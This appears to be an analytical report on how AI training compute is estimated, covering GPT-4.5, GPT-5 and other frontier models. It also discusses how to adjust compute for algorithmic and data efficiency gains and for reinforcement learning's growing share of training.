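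Epoch AI gives each of its estimates one of three confidence labels, which correspond to 90% ranges. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. The table applies these ranges to Epoch AI's estimates.

| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Label | Range implied by the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Likely | 2.1 × 10^24 to 2.1 × 10^26 |
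| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Confident | 1.3 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.3 × 10^25 | Likely | 3.3 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^26 |
| Grok 3 | 3.5 × 10^26 | Likely | 3.5 × 10^25 to 3.5 × 10^27 |
| GPT-4.5 | 3.8 × 10^26 | Likely | 3.8 × 10^25 to 3.8 × 10^27 |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative | 1.6 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^28 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | 2.1 × 10^24 to 2.0 × 10^27 |
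| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Likely | 5.8 × 10^23 to 5.8 × 10^25 |

Kimi K2.5, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, is one of the few 2026 models with a training compute figure. Epoch AI's table lists at least 21 closed models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released after GPT-5, up to May 2026, including GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro. None of them has a compute figure, either from the developer or from Epoch AI.

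As of September 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run, though a larger run could easily be among the models without a compute estimate. Nesov's forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* suggests about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest 2026 models, based on the chips and data centres available each year. Nesov thinks this figure probably applies to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and possibly to GPT-5.5. It is a reasonable guess about what the hardware allowed, but it is not evidence of how much compute either company used.

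The ranges are rough too. Epoch AI chooses the label according to the least certain of three values: compute, parameters and dataset size, so a model whose compute is fairly well known can get a wide range because nobody knows its size. The top of Grok 4's range would require about 1.4 million H100s for a year at 35% utilisation. That is nearly three times as many GPUs as Josh You estimated OpenAI had at the start of 2025, so we can safely ignore the top of the range. Epoch AI also labels GPT-4 inconsistently, using it as an example of a "Speculative" estimate in its guide but calling it "Likely" in its table.

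Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5, 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, is 18 times the estimate for GPT-4, whereas Karpathy said GPT-4.5 used ten times the pretraining compute. Ten times GPT-4's estimate is 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Both figures are well inside the range from the cluster evidence, so they don't really conflict.

The central estimate of training compute for GPT-4.5 is 5.8 times that for GPT-5, but the ranges overlap heavily, so the comparison is less certain than that ratio suggests. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the estimates and their ranges imply about a 76% chance that GPT-4.5 used more. Epoch AI is more confident, partly because of OpenAI's circumstances in 2025. The new post-training methods worked best after a lot of experimentation, which is slower and more expensive on a larger model, and OpenAI was short of time, computing capacity and suitable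 training data. These circumstances are a good reason to think GPT-4.5 used more compute, but they give little indication of how much more.

### GPT-5 and its unknown reinforcement learning

For the o-series models up to early 2025, Epoch AI assumed that the extra training used between 1% and 30% as much compute as training the base model. The figure for GPT-5 could be much higher, and OpenAI has not disclosed it.

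Let P be the pretraining compute and r the reinforcement learning compute as a fraction of P. Ignoring other post-training, the total is P × (1 + r). If r could be anywhere from 10% to 200%, the total is between 1.1 and 3 times P. The highest total is about 2.7 times the lowest, even if P is known exactly.

Epoch AI's table gives only a total for GPT-5, so any split between pretraining and reinforcement learning is an assumption. An even split would be 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP for each. The next table keeps that pretraining figure and varies the compute for reinforcement learning.

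| Reinforcement learning as a share of pretraining | GPT-5 total (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6 × 10^25 | 10% |
| 50% | 5.0 × 10^25 | 13% |
| 100% | 6.6 × 10^25 | 17% |
| 200% | 9.9 × 10^25 | 26% |

GPT-5's estimated training compute is well below GPT-4.5's in every row of the table. To match GPT-4.5's total, OpenAI would have had to use more than ten times as much compute on GPT-5's reinforcement learning as on its pretraining. The unknown amount of reinforcement learning compute is therefore unlikely, on its own, to put GPT-5 above GPT-4.5.

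Uncertainty about pretraining matters more. Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o is 1 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If GPT-5's base model was on a similar scale, adding 10% to the bottom of that range and 200% to the top gives a total between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. This slightly overlaps the cluster range for GPT-4.5, which starts at 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. GPT-5 could have used more compute than GPT-4.5, but only if nearly all the unknown values were favourable to that result.

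Reinforcement learning also complicates estimates from chip-time, because the model has to write out its attempts before it can learn from them, and chips do this less efficiently than pretraining. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% utilisation for pretraining on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. For reinforcement learning, it assumes 5% to 20% in the article and 1% to 10% in the appendix. If a developer spends equal chip-time on pretraining at 35% utilisation and reinforcement learning at 10%, applying 35% to both will overstate the total compute by more than half.

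### What goes into the total

Even someone with access to all of a developer's records would have to decide what to count as training compute. Epoch AI usually counts pretraining, including that of any existing base model the developer built on. It gives 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, of which 3.3 × 10^24 comes from its base model, DeepSeek-V3. Excluding the base would reduce R1's figure to about 0.2 × 10^24 FLOP, a small fraction of V3's.

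It makes sense to include the base model's compute when comparing finished models, because R1 could not exist without its base. But if we included it for every model when adding up a company's total, we would count the same compute repeatedly. Denain and Wu count a base model only once when they add up final training runs.

Training compute is harder to define for distilled models. In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually larger. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B by further training a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on R1's answers. Epoch AI lists the model without a compute figure, and its total depends almost entirely on which training is counted. The table below assumes 10 billion tokens of extra training and uses Epoch AI's figure for Llama 3.3 70B as the base model's compute.

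| What the total includes | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Only the extra training on R1's answers | 4 × 10^21 |
| Also the Llama base model | 6.9 × 10^24 |
| Also the training of the teacher, R1 | 1.04 × 10^25 |
| Also experiments and failed runs, at 1.2 to 4 times the subtotal | 1.2 × 10^25 to 4.2 × 10^25 |

The highest total for the same model is about 10,000 times the lowest. Including the teacher model's compute raises the total above 10^25 FLOP, a level at which EU law places extra duties on developers, although the legal rules for counting compute may differ from a researcher's.

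There are reasonable arguments for and against counting a teacher model's compute toward its student's total. The student gets part of its ability from the teacher, so leaving the teacher out makes the student's training look more efficient than it was. But R1 had several students, and adding its full compute to each one's total would count that compute several times. It would also always rank a student above its teacher. If OpenAI had used GPT-4.5 to write training text for GPT-5, GPT-5's total under this rule would be about 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would reverse the order of the two. Outsiders do not know whether OpenAI did this. Developers rarely disclose such use, though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

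One compromise is to include the compute the teacher used to generate the student's training text, but not the compute used to train the teacher. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per active parameter, so a teacher with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^23 FLOP to generate a trillion tokens. Training a student with 10 billion parameters on those tokens takes only 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Generating the text therefore takes more than three times as much compute as training the student on it, so synthetic data is not negligible even when the teacher's own training is excluded.

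Experiments and failed runs can add more to the total than anything else. Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model, including failed attempts and evaluations, took 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run. For GPT-4.5 this would mean 4.6 × 10^26 to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Their evidence came from GPT-3, the similarly sized OPT-175B and BLOOM, and Meta's AI infrastructure, so it may be out of date.

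Denain and Wu found a larger gap. In 2024, final training runs took about $500 million of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on compute for research and development, or 9.6%. The shares were 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese developers whose stock-market filings disclosed their spending. OpenAI's total was about ten times what it spent on final runs, but multiplying GPT-4.5's FLOP by ten would overstate the compute used to develop it. The spending also covered basic research and models that OpenAI never released, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they yield fewer operations per dollar.

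Two estimates of the same run can also differ solely because their methods treat failed work differently. The formula of six times parameters times tokens covers only the run that produced the model. An estimate from chips and calendar time may also include days that engineers lost to crashes or spent redoing work after an error, unless the utilisation figure already allows for them.

For ranking two models, the most useful total is the compute used to train the base model plus the compute used in the final training, counted the same way for both. An estimator should list compute for the teacher model, synthetic data and experiments separately, because outsiders know so little about these amounts that including them would mostly add noise. Estimating how much compute a company used to reach a given capability requires the wider total, despite its uncertainty.

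### How much error to assume

The uncertainty range around an estimate should depend on the evidence behind it. If the developer has published the active parameters and training tokens, a factor of 3 either way is cautious. If the estimate relies on reported clusters, durations or costs, a factor of 10 is safer. For a recent closed model such as GPT-5, where outsiders have to guess most of the inputs, Epoch AI's factor of 31 is a reasonable default until better evidence narrows it. GPT-6.2 Astra and the other models left blank have no central estimate, so no range can be given.

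Comparing two estimates combines their errors. If the errors are independent, the 90% range for the ratio is a factor of 4.7 either way for two "Confident" figures and a factor of 26 for two "Likely" figures. Smaller differences could come from errors in the estimates alone. The estimate for GPT-4.5 is 18 times the estimate for GPT-4, but the ranges are too wide to show that GPT-4.5 used more compute.

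Karpathy's statement is better evidence in that case, because someone with inside knowledge compared the two runs directly. A direct comparison avoids the errors in both totals, so it is worth looking for one before dividing one estimate by another. Without a direct comparison, only very large gaps between estimates are reliable. GPT-4.5's estimate is about 115 times that of DeepSeek-V3, and since DeepSeek-V3's figure is "Confident", the uncertainty in that ratio is a factor of 13 in either direction. GPT-4.5 almost certainly used more compute, probably by at least a factor of nine.

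## Adjusting for better algorithms and data

Training compute doesn't measure how well a developer used that compute. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from 2025, with about as much compute as GPT-3 from 2020, but the newer model does far better on the MMLU exam questions. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses this pair to estimate that the compute needed to reach the same score has fallen by a factor of two to five each year.

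### Effective compute

Researchers fold this improvement into the compute figure by multiplying:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

Suppose a new model uses ten times the raw compute of one from two years earlier, and efficiency triples each year. Relative to the older model's methods, the efficiency gain is 3 × 3 = 9, so effective compute has grown 10 × 9 = 90 times, or just under two orders of magnitude. A comparison of raw compute would leave out almost half of that increase, measured in orders of magnitude.

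The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves each year. If efficiency doubled each year, the same model would have 40 times the effective compute of its predecessor, and if it rose tenfold each year, the model would have 1,000 times as much. Published estimates of the yearly rate cover that range and more.

The formula also assumes that a better method saves the same fraction of compute at every scale. On a chart of capability against the logarithm of compute, the new method would shift the whole line left without changing its slope. If the new line is steeper, the method saves a larger fraction of compute in big training runs than in small ones, so the saving can't be expressed as a single number.

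### How researchers estimate the gain

The most direct method is to choose a benchmark score and track the smallest amount of compute used to reach it over time. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (Scher, 2025) did this for models released between 2023 and 2025. The required compute fell 16-fold a year at the median score level and about 60-fold a year in a weighted average. Results for individual score levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, partly because some trend lines are based on only two or three models.

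The estimated rate of progress can depend heavily on the performance level chosen. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found that the compute needed to classify 60% of images correctly halved every 7.7 months, which is about threefold a year. For 88% of images, it halved every 0.67 months, which would be a factor of about 250,000 over a year and is not credible.

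Scher's figures also measure catch-up, meaning how fast developers can match an earlier model's capabilities with less training compute. These developers know that those capabilities are achievable and can train on the earlier model's answers. A developer at the frontier has neither advantage, so catch-up rates probably overstate how much more it can get from its own compute each year.

A second approach is to fit one equation to many models at once. The third is to train models with old and new methods side by side, which gives the cleanest comparison but is too expensive for outsiders to do at frontier scale.

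### The first large estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used the second method on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They took the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues and let parameters and data become more effective over time:

L = E + A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the yearly growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. Compute is proportional to N × D, so compute efficiency grows at the rate a + b. The paper's preferred version leaves out E because the data were insufficient to estimate it reliably.

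"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is an efficiency gain of about 2.7 times a year, usually rounded to three. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the gain is about 22,000 times. Raw compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, so it accounted for a little under two thirds of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale.

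Ho and colleagues themselves doubted the 22,000 figure. No pair of models in their data showed a gain even half that large, and they warned that some improvements might work only at large scale. Their method also could not separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data.

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) raises a different problem. The equation gives every developer the same efficiency on a given date, but some have better methods than others, and developers choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. If those with better methods use less data, the fit understates the value of data and overstates yearly progress. If they use more data, both errors reverse.

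One comparison suggests that the estimated growth rate is too high. Controlled experiments put the data exponent β at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. The yearly logarithmic growth rate is calculated by dividing by this exponent, so it could be about nine times too high. Correcting the whole estimate by that factor would reduce it from 2.7 times a year to about 1.1. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two exponents could differ for other reasons. The discrepancy is still a good reason not to treat "three times a year" as a measured constant.

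### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They trained small transformers with one modern component removed at a time and measured how much extra compute each model needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

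The savings also overlapped. When the team compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading type of language network before transformers, they measured a 7.9-fold saving, whereas multiplying the separate gains had predicted 21.7-fold. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better datasets and better ways of splitting text into tokens raised the total to about 76-fold. The 22,000 figure is about 290 times larger than that.

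The team then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, on the same web text. They subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 from the loss and fitted a power law to the remainder:

loss above the floor = A / C^α

The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. If the LSTM's compute increases tenfold, the transformer needs only 10^(0.067/0.093), or about 5.2, times more compute to match its performance. The transformer's advantage therefore nearly doubles with each order of magnitude of compute. A transformer without the components added since 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one, so the gain from those components hardly changes with scale.

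The other scale-dependent change was a correction in 2022, when developers learned to train smaller models on more text. The older advice, to train larger models on less text, works about as well as the newer advice at some small scales but falls behind as compute grows.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the move from LSTMs to transformers multiplied efficiency by 352, the 2022 correction by 3.7 and everything else by 2.6. The total gain was about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year since 2012. The first two gains, which depend on the amount of compute, made up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain over a decade might be only 20 times, or about 1.3 times a year.

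The 2023 figure of 3,360 extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, whose largest training runs used around 10^17 FLOP. When the team changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% either way, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The claim that large runs gained more than small ones is much safer than the figure itself.

The measured growth in efficiency also depends on the reference method. If a developer trained a larger mixture-of-experts transformer every year without changing its methods, its efficiency gain over an LSTM would rise by about 63% a year, because extra compute widens the gap between the two designs. Compared with an ordinary transformer, the same models would have a constant twofold gain, so the growth rate would be zero.

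The growth rate of zero against an ordinary transformer depends on an assumption that may be wrong. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found mixture-of-experts gains of 7 times at 10^22 FLOP and 20 times at 10^20 FLOP, and in both the gains grew with compute. If the gains do grow, that rate would be above zero, but it would still differ from the rate against an LSTM. A figure for effective compute therefore means little without a named reference method and scale.

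### Evidence from 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied existing models instead of training their own. They collected training compute and scores for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their main benchmark was MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and they adjusted scores for lucky guesses. They split the differences between models into four parts: compute, progress shared by all developers, the developer's own methods, and factors specific to the individual model.

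A percentage score cannot rise past 100, so they converted each score p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). In their results, ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^0.79, or about 2.2. A 50% score, which is even odds, rises to odds of 2.2 to 1, or about 69%. The next table applies the same coefficient to other starting scores.

| Starting score | With 10 times the compute | With 100 times the compute |
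|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 55% |
| 50% | 69% | 83% |
| 80% | 90% | 95% |

The same coefficient converts other effects into compute. After allowing for compute and developer, models from the last period, July 2024 to March 2025, scored 0.69 higher in log-odds than models from the first, October 2022 to September 2023. Dividing 0.69 by the coefficient, 0.79, gives 0.88 orders of magnitude. Shared progress therefore raised scores as much as multiplying compute by 7.5 would have, or by about 3.5 a year between the midpoints of the two periods.

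The data behind that average don't show a steady yearly multiplier. The shared gain was already 0.70 in the middle period and did not rise afterwards, although the uncertainty is large enough that a modest improvement could have gone undetected.

Differences between models were much larger. Even after allowing for compute, date and developer, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th. A single multiplier for a company's methods could therefore be badly wrong for any one of its models. Some of this spread probably doesn't reflect real differences in efficiency, because a model tuned for another purpose can score poorly on MMLU-Pro.

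### How much of frontier performance is compute

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. Across all 809 models, however, compute explained 32% of the differences in scores, and 45% for the major developers alone.

The frontier result rests largely on comparing two top models, Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023 and GPT-4.5. Llama 2 70B scored 30.2% and GPT-4.5 scored 84.6%, a difference of 2.5 in log-odds. Mertens and colleagues estimate that extra compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and OpenAI's methods 0.3. They subtract 1.3 because GPT-4.5 did worse than they estimate other OpenAI models would have with that much compute.

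Their compute figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, is a website's estimate and is ten times Epoch AI's. With Epoch AI's figure and the same coefficient, extra compute would add 2.1. That is still over 80% of the rise, so the conclusion holds.

The result holds up less well for DeepSeek-V3, the top model in a check that leaves out the website's estimates. Mertens and colleagues put V3's training compute at about 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP. That is close to the figure from counting all 671 billion parameters for each token, although only 37 billion are active. Epoch AI's figure is 3.3 × 10^24, only four times the compute of Llama 2 70B. With that figure, compute would explain about 0.5 of a 1.8-point rise in log-odds, or roughly a quarter.

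This check is rough, because correcting every mixture-of-experts model would also change the coefficient. But it suggests the share of a frontier model's lead over Llama 2 that is due to compute varies widely. GPT-4.5 got most of its lead from scale, and DeepSeek-V3 probably got most of its lead from better methods and data.

The coefficient also varies with model size. Among the major developers, ten times the compute added 1.10 to the log-odds for the smaller half of models and 0.47 for the larger half. At 0.47, ten times the compute would raise a 50% score to about 61%, not 69%. However, 0.47 may be too low, because errors in compute estimates tend to flatten a fitted slope and large closed models have the least accurate estimates.

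Mertens and colleagues also left out reasoning models, which now dominate the frontier, because they had no data on inference compute. Their data end in March 2025, before GPT-5. The 809 models are less varied than they might appear, since the 770 from the main source share just 211 base models. Results for scale were similar on a second benchmark, of competition mathematics, but the estimates there were 11 times for shared progress and 186 times for the spread within companies.

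### Whether the two studies conflict

Gundlach and colleagues found that the value of a better method depends on scale, while Mertens and colleagues measured shared progress as one multiplier for all scales. Both could be right, because nearly all of the 3,360-fold gain came from changes made by the end of 2022, and the 809 models came later. A constant multiplier could describe two years of work on transformers fairly well, even if it poorly describes the decade that produced them.

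Mertens and colleagues also tested whether new methods helped large models more, in which case the benefit of extra compute should grow over time. Their coefficient rose from 0.64 in the first period to about 0.77 and 0.80 in the next two, but the increases were smaller than their standard errors. The results are therefore consistent with either a constant gain or a moderately scale-dependent one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also had too few models to answer this question, and its efficiency estimates covered a very wide range.

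The studies disagree about what "due to compute" means. Mertens and colleagues credit compute with whatever a larger training run adds with the methods of the time. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the same compute would have added far less with an LSTM. Both the compute and the transformer were necessary, so there is no unique way to divide the credit between them.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability proportionally until the available training compute becomes the limit. Further improvements then have no effect until someone builds a larger cluster. Real methods are unlikely to hit such a hard limit, but the example shows that measured progress could be fast even if progress with a fixed amount of training compute is slow.

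### Why better data looks like a better algorithm

The formula of six FLOP per parameter per token gives the same compute for a token from a physics textbook as for one from a spam page. If a developer switches to better text and a model of the same size reaches the same loss with a third of the tokens, training takes a third of the compute. A researcher would record a threefold efficiency gain even if the developer had not changed the training code.

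Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for everything that compute does not explain. Training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Raw compute already includes that growth, because training on more tokens takes more compute, but it does not measure the quality of the text.

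Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to measure the contributions of algorithms and data separately. They trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the oldest text to the newest helped as much as using 12 times the compute, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute.

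Multiplying those figures gives 44, but the newest text and recipe together gave an improvement of only 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. As in the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, combining separate improvements overstates the total. Patel and Han also caution that many new recipes were valuable mainly because they kept very large training runs from failing, which small experiments cannot show.

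The value of data also depends on the test. Models trained on The Pile did worse than models trained on an older dataset of web pages linked from Reddit, probably because The Pile's patents, legal opinions and scientific papers were little help with simple questions in everyday English. The order might well have been different on a law exam.

Other evidence suggests that recipes contribute more. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (Gundlach, 2026) analysed a public competition to train a GPT-2-sized model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. The competitors all use the same text, and their progress is consistent with an efficiency gain of about 1.6 times a year since 2019. Some of their tricks probably work only at that size. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* adds that one new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) by itself roughly halves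 the compute needed.

### Repetition and filtering

A developer with too little good text can train on it several times, but the model learns less from each additional pass. OpenAI may have gone through GPT-2's training text about ten times. Karpathy later matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, using fewer than 30 billion training tokens instead of an estimated 100 billion. Gundlach thinks much of this reduction came from training once on a larger dataset, and that better text quality alone accounted for perhaps a two- to fourfold gain over the period.

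A strict filter leaves better text but less of it, so a large training run has to repeat it. Patel and Han say that training for dozens of passes over a small, clean dataset gives worse results than training on a larger dataset of lower average quality. Forethought cites a study in which, with enough compute, not filtering at all worked best. A filter that looks like a large efficiency gain in a small experiment could be no help at the frontier.

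Developers can also have a language model rewrite good text in new words, which worked better than repeating the text in one recent open recipe. Distillation can save even more compute. DistilBERT, an early example from 2019, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. A gain in effective compute should let a developer build a better model with the same compute. Distillation of this kind would not let the developer build something better than the teacher, so the apparent gain of more than 30 times, which counts only the student's compute, is not a gain in effective compute.

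### Small models trained on far more text

Developers often deliberately overtrain small models, meaning they use far more text than the 20 or so tokens per parameter that give the lowest loss for the compute. This is an inefficient use of training compute, but it can be worthwhile because a small model is cheaper to use. Patel and Han say that frontier models are trained at up to 100 times the compute-optimal ratio.

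The loss formula refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much the loss rises when a model is trained on more tokens per parameter than is optimal. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 14 trillion tokens would use the same compute as Chinchilla, but with 100 times as many tokens per parameter.

| | Chinchilla | Overtrained model | Compute-optimal model with the same loss |
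|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 7 billion | 29 billion |
| Tokens | 1.4 trillion | 14 trillion | 0.58 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5.9 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| Loss | 1.97 | 2.03 | 2.03 |

The overtrained model needs 5.7 times as much training compute as the compute-optimal model with the same loss, but it costs about a quarter as much to run. This makes it clearly the better choice for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

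It complicates comparisons of training compute, though. Someone who compared the two models with equal loss would conclude that the smaller one's developer was much less capable, even though both models follow the same formula and differ only in purpose. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B had about 1,600 training tokens per active parameter, 80 times Chinchilla's ratio. The penalty may be smaller for a mixture-of-experts model, because its inactive parameters also store knowledge. The formula also comes from experiments at much lower ratios, so it may be less accurate at this one.

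### When one multiplier is enough

The main estimates differ partly because researchers measured different things.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining loss, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining loss against an LSTM, with growing compute | 2.1 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same, with compute fixed at 10^16 FLOP | 1.3 times |
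| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro, progress shared by all developers | 3.5 times |
| Patel and Han | Easy benchmarks at 10^19 FLOP, public recipes and text | 1.6 times |
| Scher | Catching up with an older model's benchmark score | 16 to 60 times |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training, including post-training | 10 times |

Averaging these rates would be a mistake, because comparing base models by loss requires a rate measured on loss, while comparing finished products requires one measured on benchmarks. In *What's going on with AI progress and trends as of 5/2025*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated overall progress at about 4.5 times a year but guessed that progress on loss alone had fallen to somewhat below three times a year, as companies focused more on other kinds of training.

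A single multiplier is reasonably safe for comparing two models that have the same general design and similar training compute and were released within about a year of each other. Over one year, annual improvement rates of 3x and 10x give results that differ by a factor of about three, which is no worse than the error in a good compute estimate. Over five years, the same rates give multipliers of 243 and 100,000.

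The multiplier is also more reliable for an average over many developers than for any one model. In 2026, Magic, a small AI company, matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about one-fiftieth of the compute. Adjusting for release date would not have predicted this difference, since both models came out in the same year.

A rate measured at the frontier may include gains that appear only with large amounts of compute, so it can exaggerate what someone with a small cluster could do. Scher's catch-up rates are better for estimating this if the developer is free to learn from stronger models. *The Closing Window* (2026), which discusses how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites rates from 3 to 60 times a year. Over two years, those rates would cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 9 to 3,600.

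A general rate can fail even over a short period, as GPT-5 shows. On Epoch AI's central estimates, GPT-4.5 used 5.8 times as much training compute as GPT-5, which came out just over five months later. If efficiency tripled every year, it would have improved 1.6-fold in that time, and if it grew tenfold every year, 2.8-fold. GPT-5 would then have had between 28% and 48% of GPT-4.5's effective compute, so we would expect it to be weaker. To match GPT-4.5's effective compute, OpenAI would have needed efficiency to grow more than 50-fold a year. The compute estimates are uncertain enough to explain part of the gap, but much of it probably came from reinforcement learning, which most of these rates barely include.

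## Accounting for reinforcement learning and inference compute

A model's training compute includes both pretraining and reinforcement learning, which improve capability by different amounts for the same compute. If two models were each trained with 10^26 FLOP, but reinforcement learning used 1% of it for one and half of it for the other, there would be no reason to expect them to be equally capable. Training compute also leaves out inference compute, which can change a model's test score as much as a new release does.

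### Why OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5

Post-training typically took about 1% as much compute as pretraining until around September 2024, when researchers developed methods for training reasoning models. According to Epoch AI, tripling post-training compute with these methods helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. It also took about a hundredth as much additional compute, because developers were tripling a much smaller amount.

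Epoch AI estimates that a developer could therefore cut pretraining about tenfold and still get the same performance. It illustrates this with round numbers for a model like GPT-4.5:

| | Pretraining | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older methods | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
| Reasoning methods | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |

The total falls by a factor of 9.2. All of the saving is in pretraining, because the developer spends $2 million on post-training in both cases, although it gets more for that money in the second.

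Epoch AI says the tenfold estimate comes from limited data and depends on the benchmark. The $200 million figure is only illustrative, because Epoch AI expects GPT-4.5 cost slightly less than Grok 4, which cost around $500 million.

The calculation explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch AI says OpenAI lacked the time, computing capacity and specially designed training tasks to do this on such a large model. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, but Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, because OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a small one.

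SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o's base model, so post-training alone drove 18 months of gains. It also reports that OpenAI has since fixed its "pretraining problems". If so, another reason OpenAI stayed with a smaller model may be that its larger pretraining runs had gone badly. Both explanations could be true, and outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

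### Why the saving cannot repeat

Developers could scale up reinforcement learning without greatly increasing total training compute only while it was a small part of that total. If reinforcement learning compute starts at a fraction r of pretraining compute and grows by a factor of k, with pretraining compute held fixed, the total grows by a factor of (1 + kr) / (1 + r).

| Reinforcement learning as a share of pretraining | Total after tripling it | Total after increasing it tenfold |
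|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.02 times | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 1.18 times | 1.8 times |
| 50% | 1.7 times | 4 times |
| 100% | 2 times | 5.5 times |
| 200% | 2.3 times | 7 times |

Epoch AI cites an estimate that compute for this kind of post-training could grow tenfold every four months. Starting at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining after eight months. Another eight months at that pace would multiply total training compute by about 50, so Epoch AI thought in September 2025 that the growth could not last much more than a year.

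Each further cut in pretraining would also save less. If a second breakthrough allowed another tenfold cut, the total in Epoch AI's example would fall from $22 million to $4 million, a factor of 5.5. A third tenfold cut would save less than half of the remaining $4 million.

Counting in FLOP also understates reinforcement learning's share of chip time, because its chip utilisation is lower. At the midpoints of Epoch AI's utilisation ranges, each operation takes twice as much chip time as in pretraining, so when the two use equal FLOP, reinforcement learning takes two thirds of their combined chip time.

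### How much reinforcement learning buys

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford made the most discussed estimate of the returns. His *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1, both showing scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. OpenAI varied the compute for reinforcement learning in one chart and the inference compute in the other, each over a roughly hundredfold range. The extra inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the extra reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

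The slope for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, so the same gain takes twice as many orders of magnitude:

increase in reinforcement learning = (increase in inference compute)²

Tripling inference compute is therefore worth about ten times the reinforcement learning, and a hundredfold increase is worth about 10,000 times.

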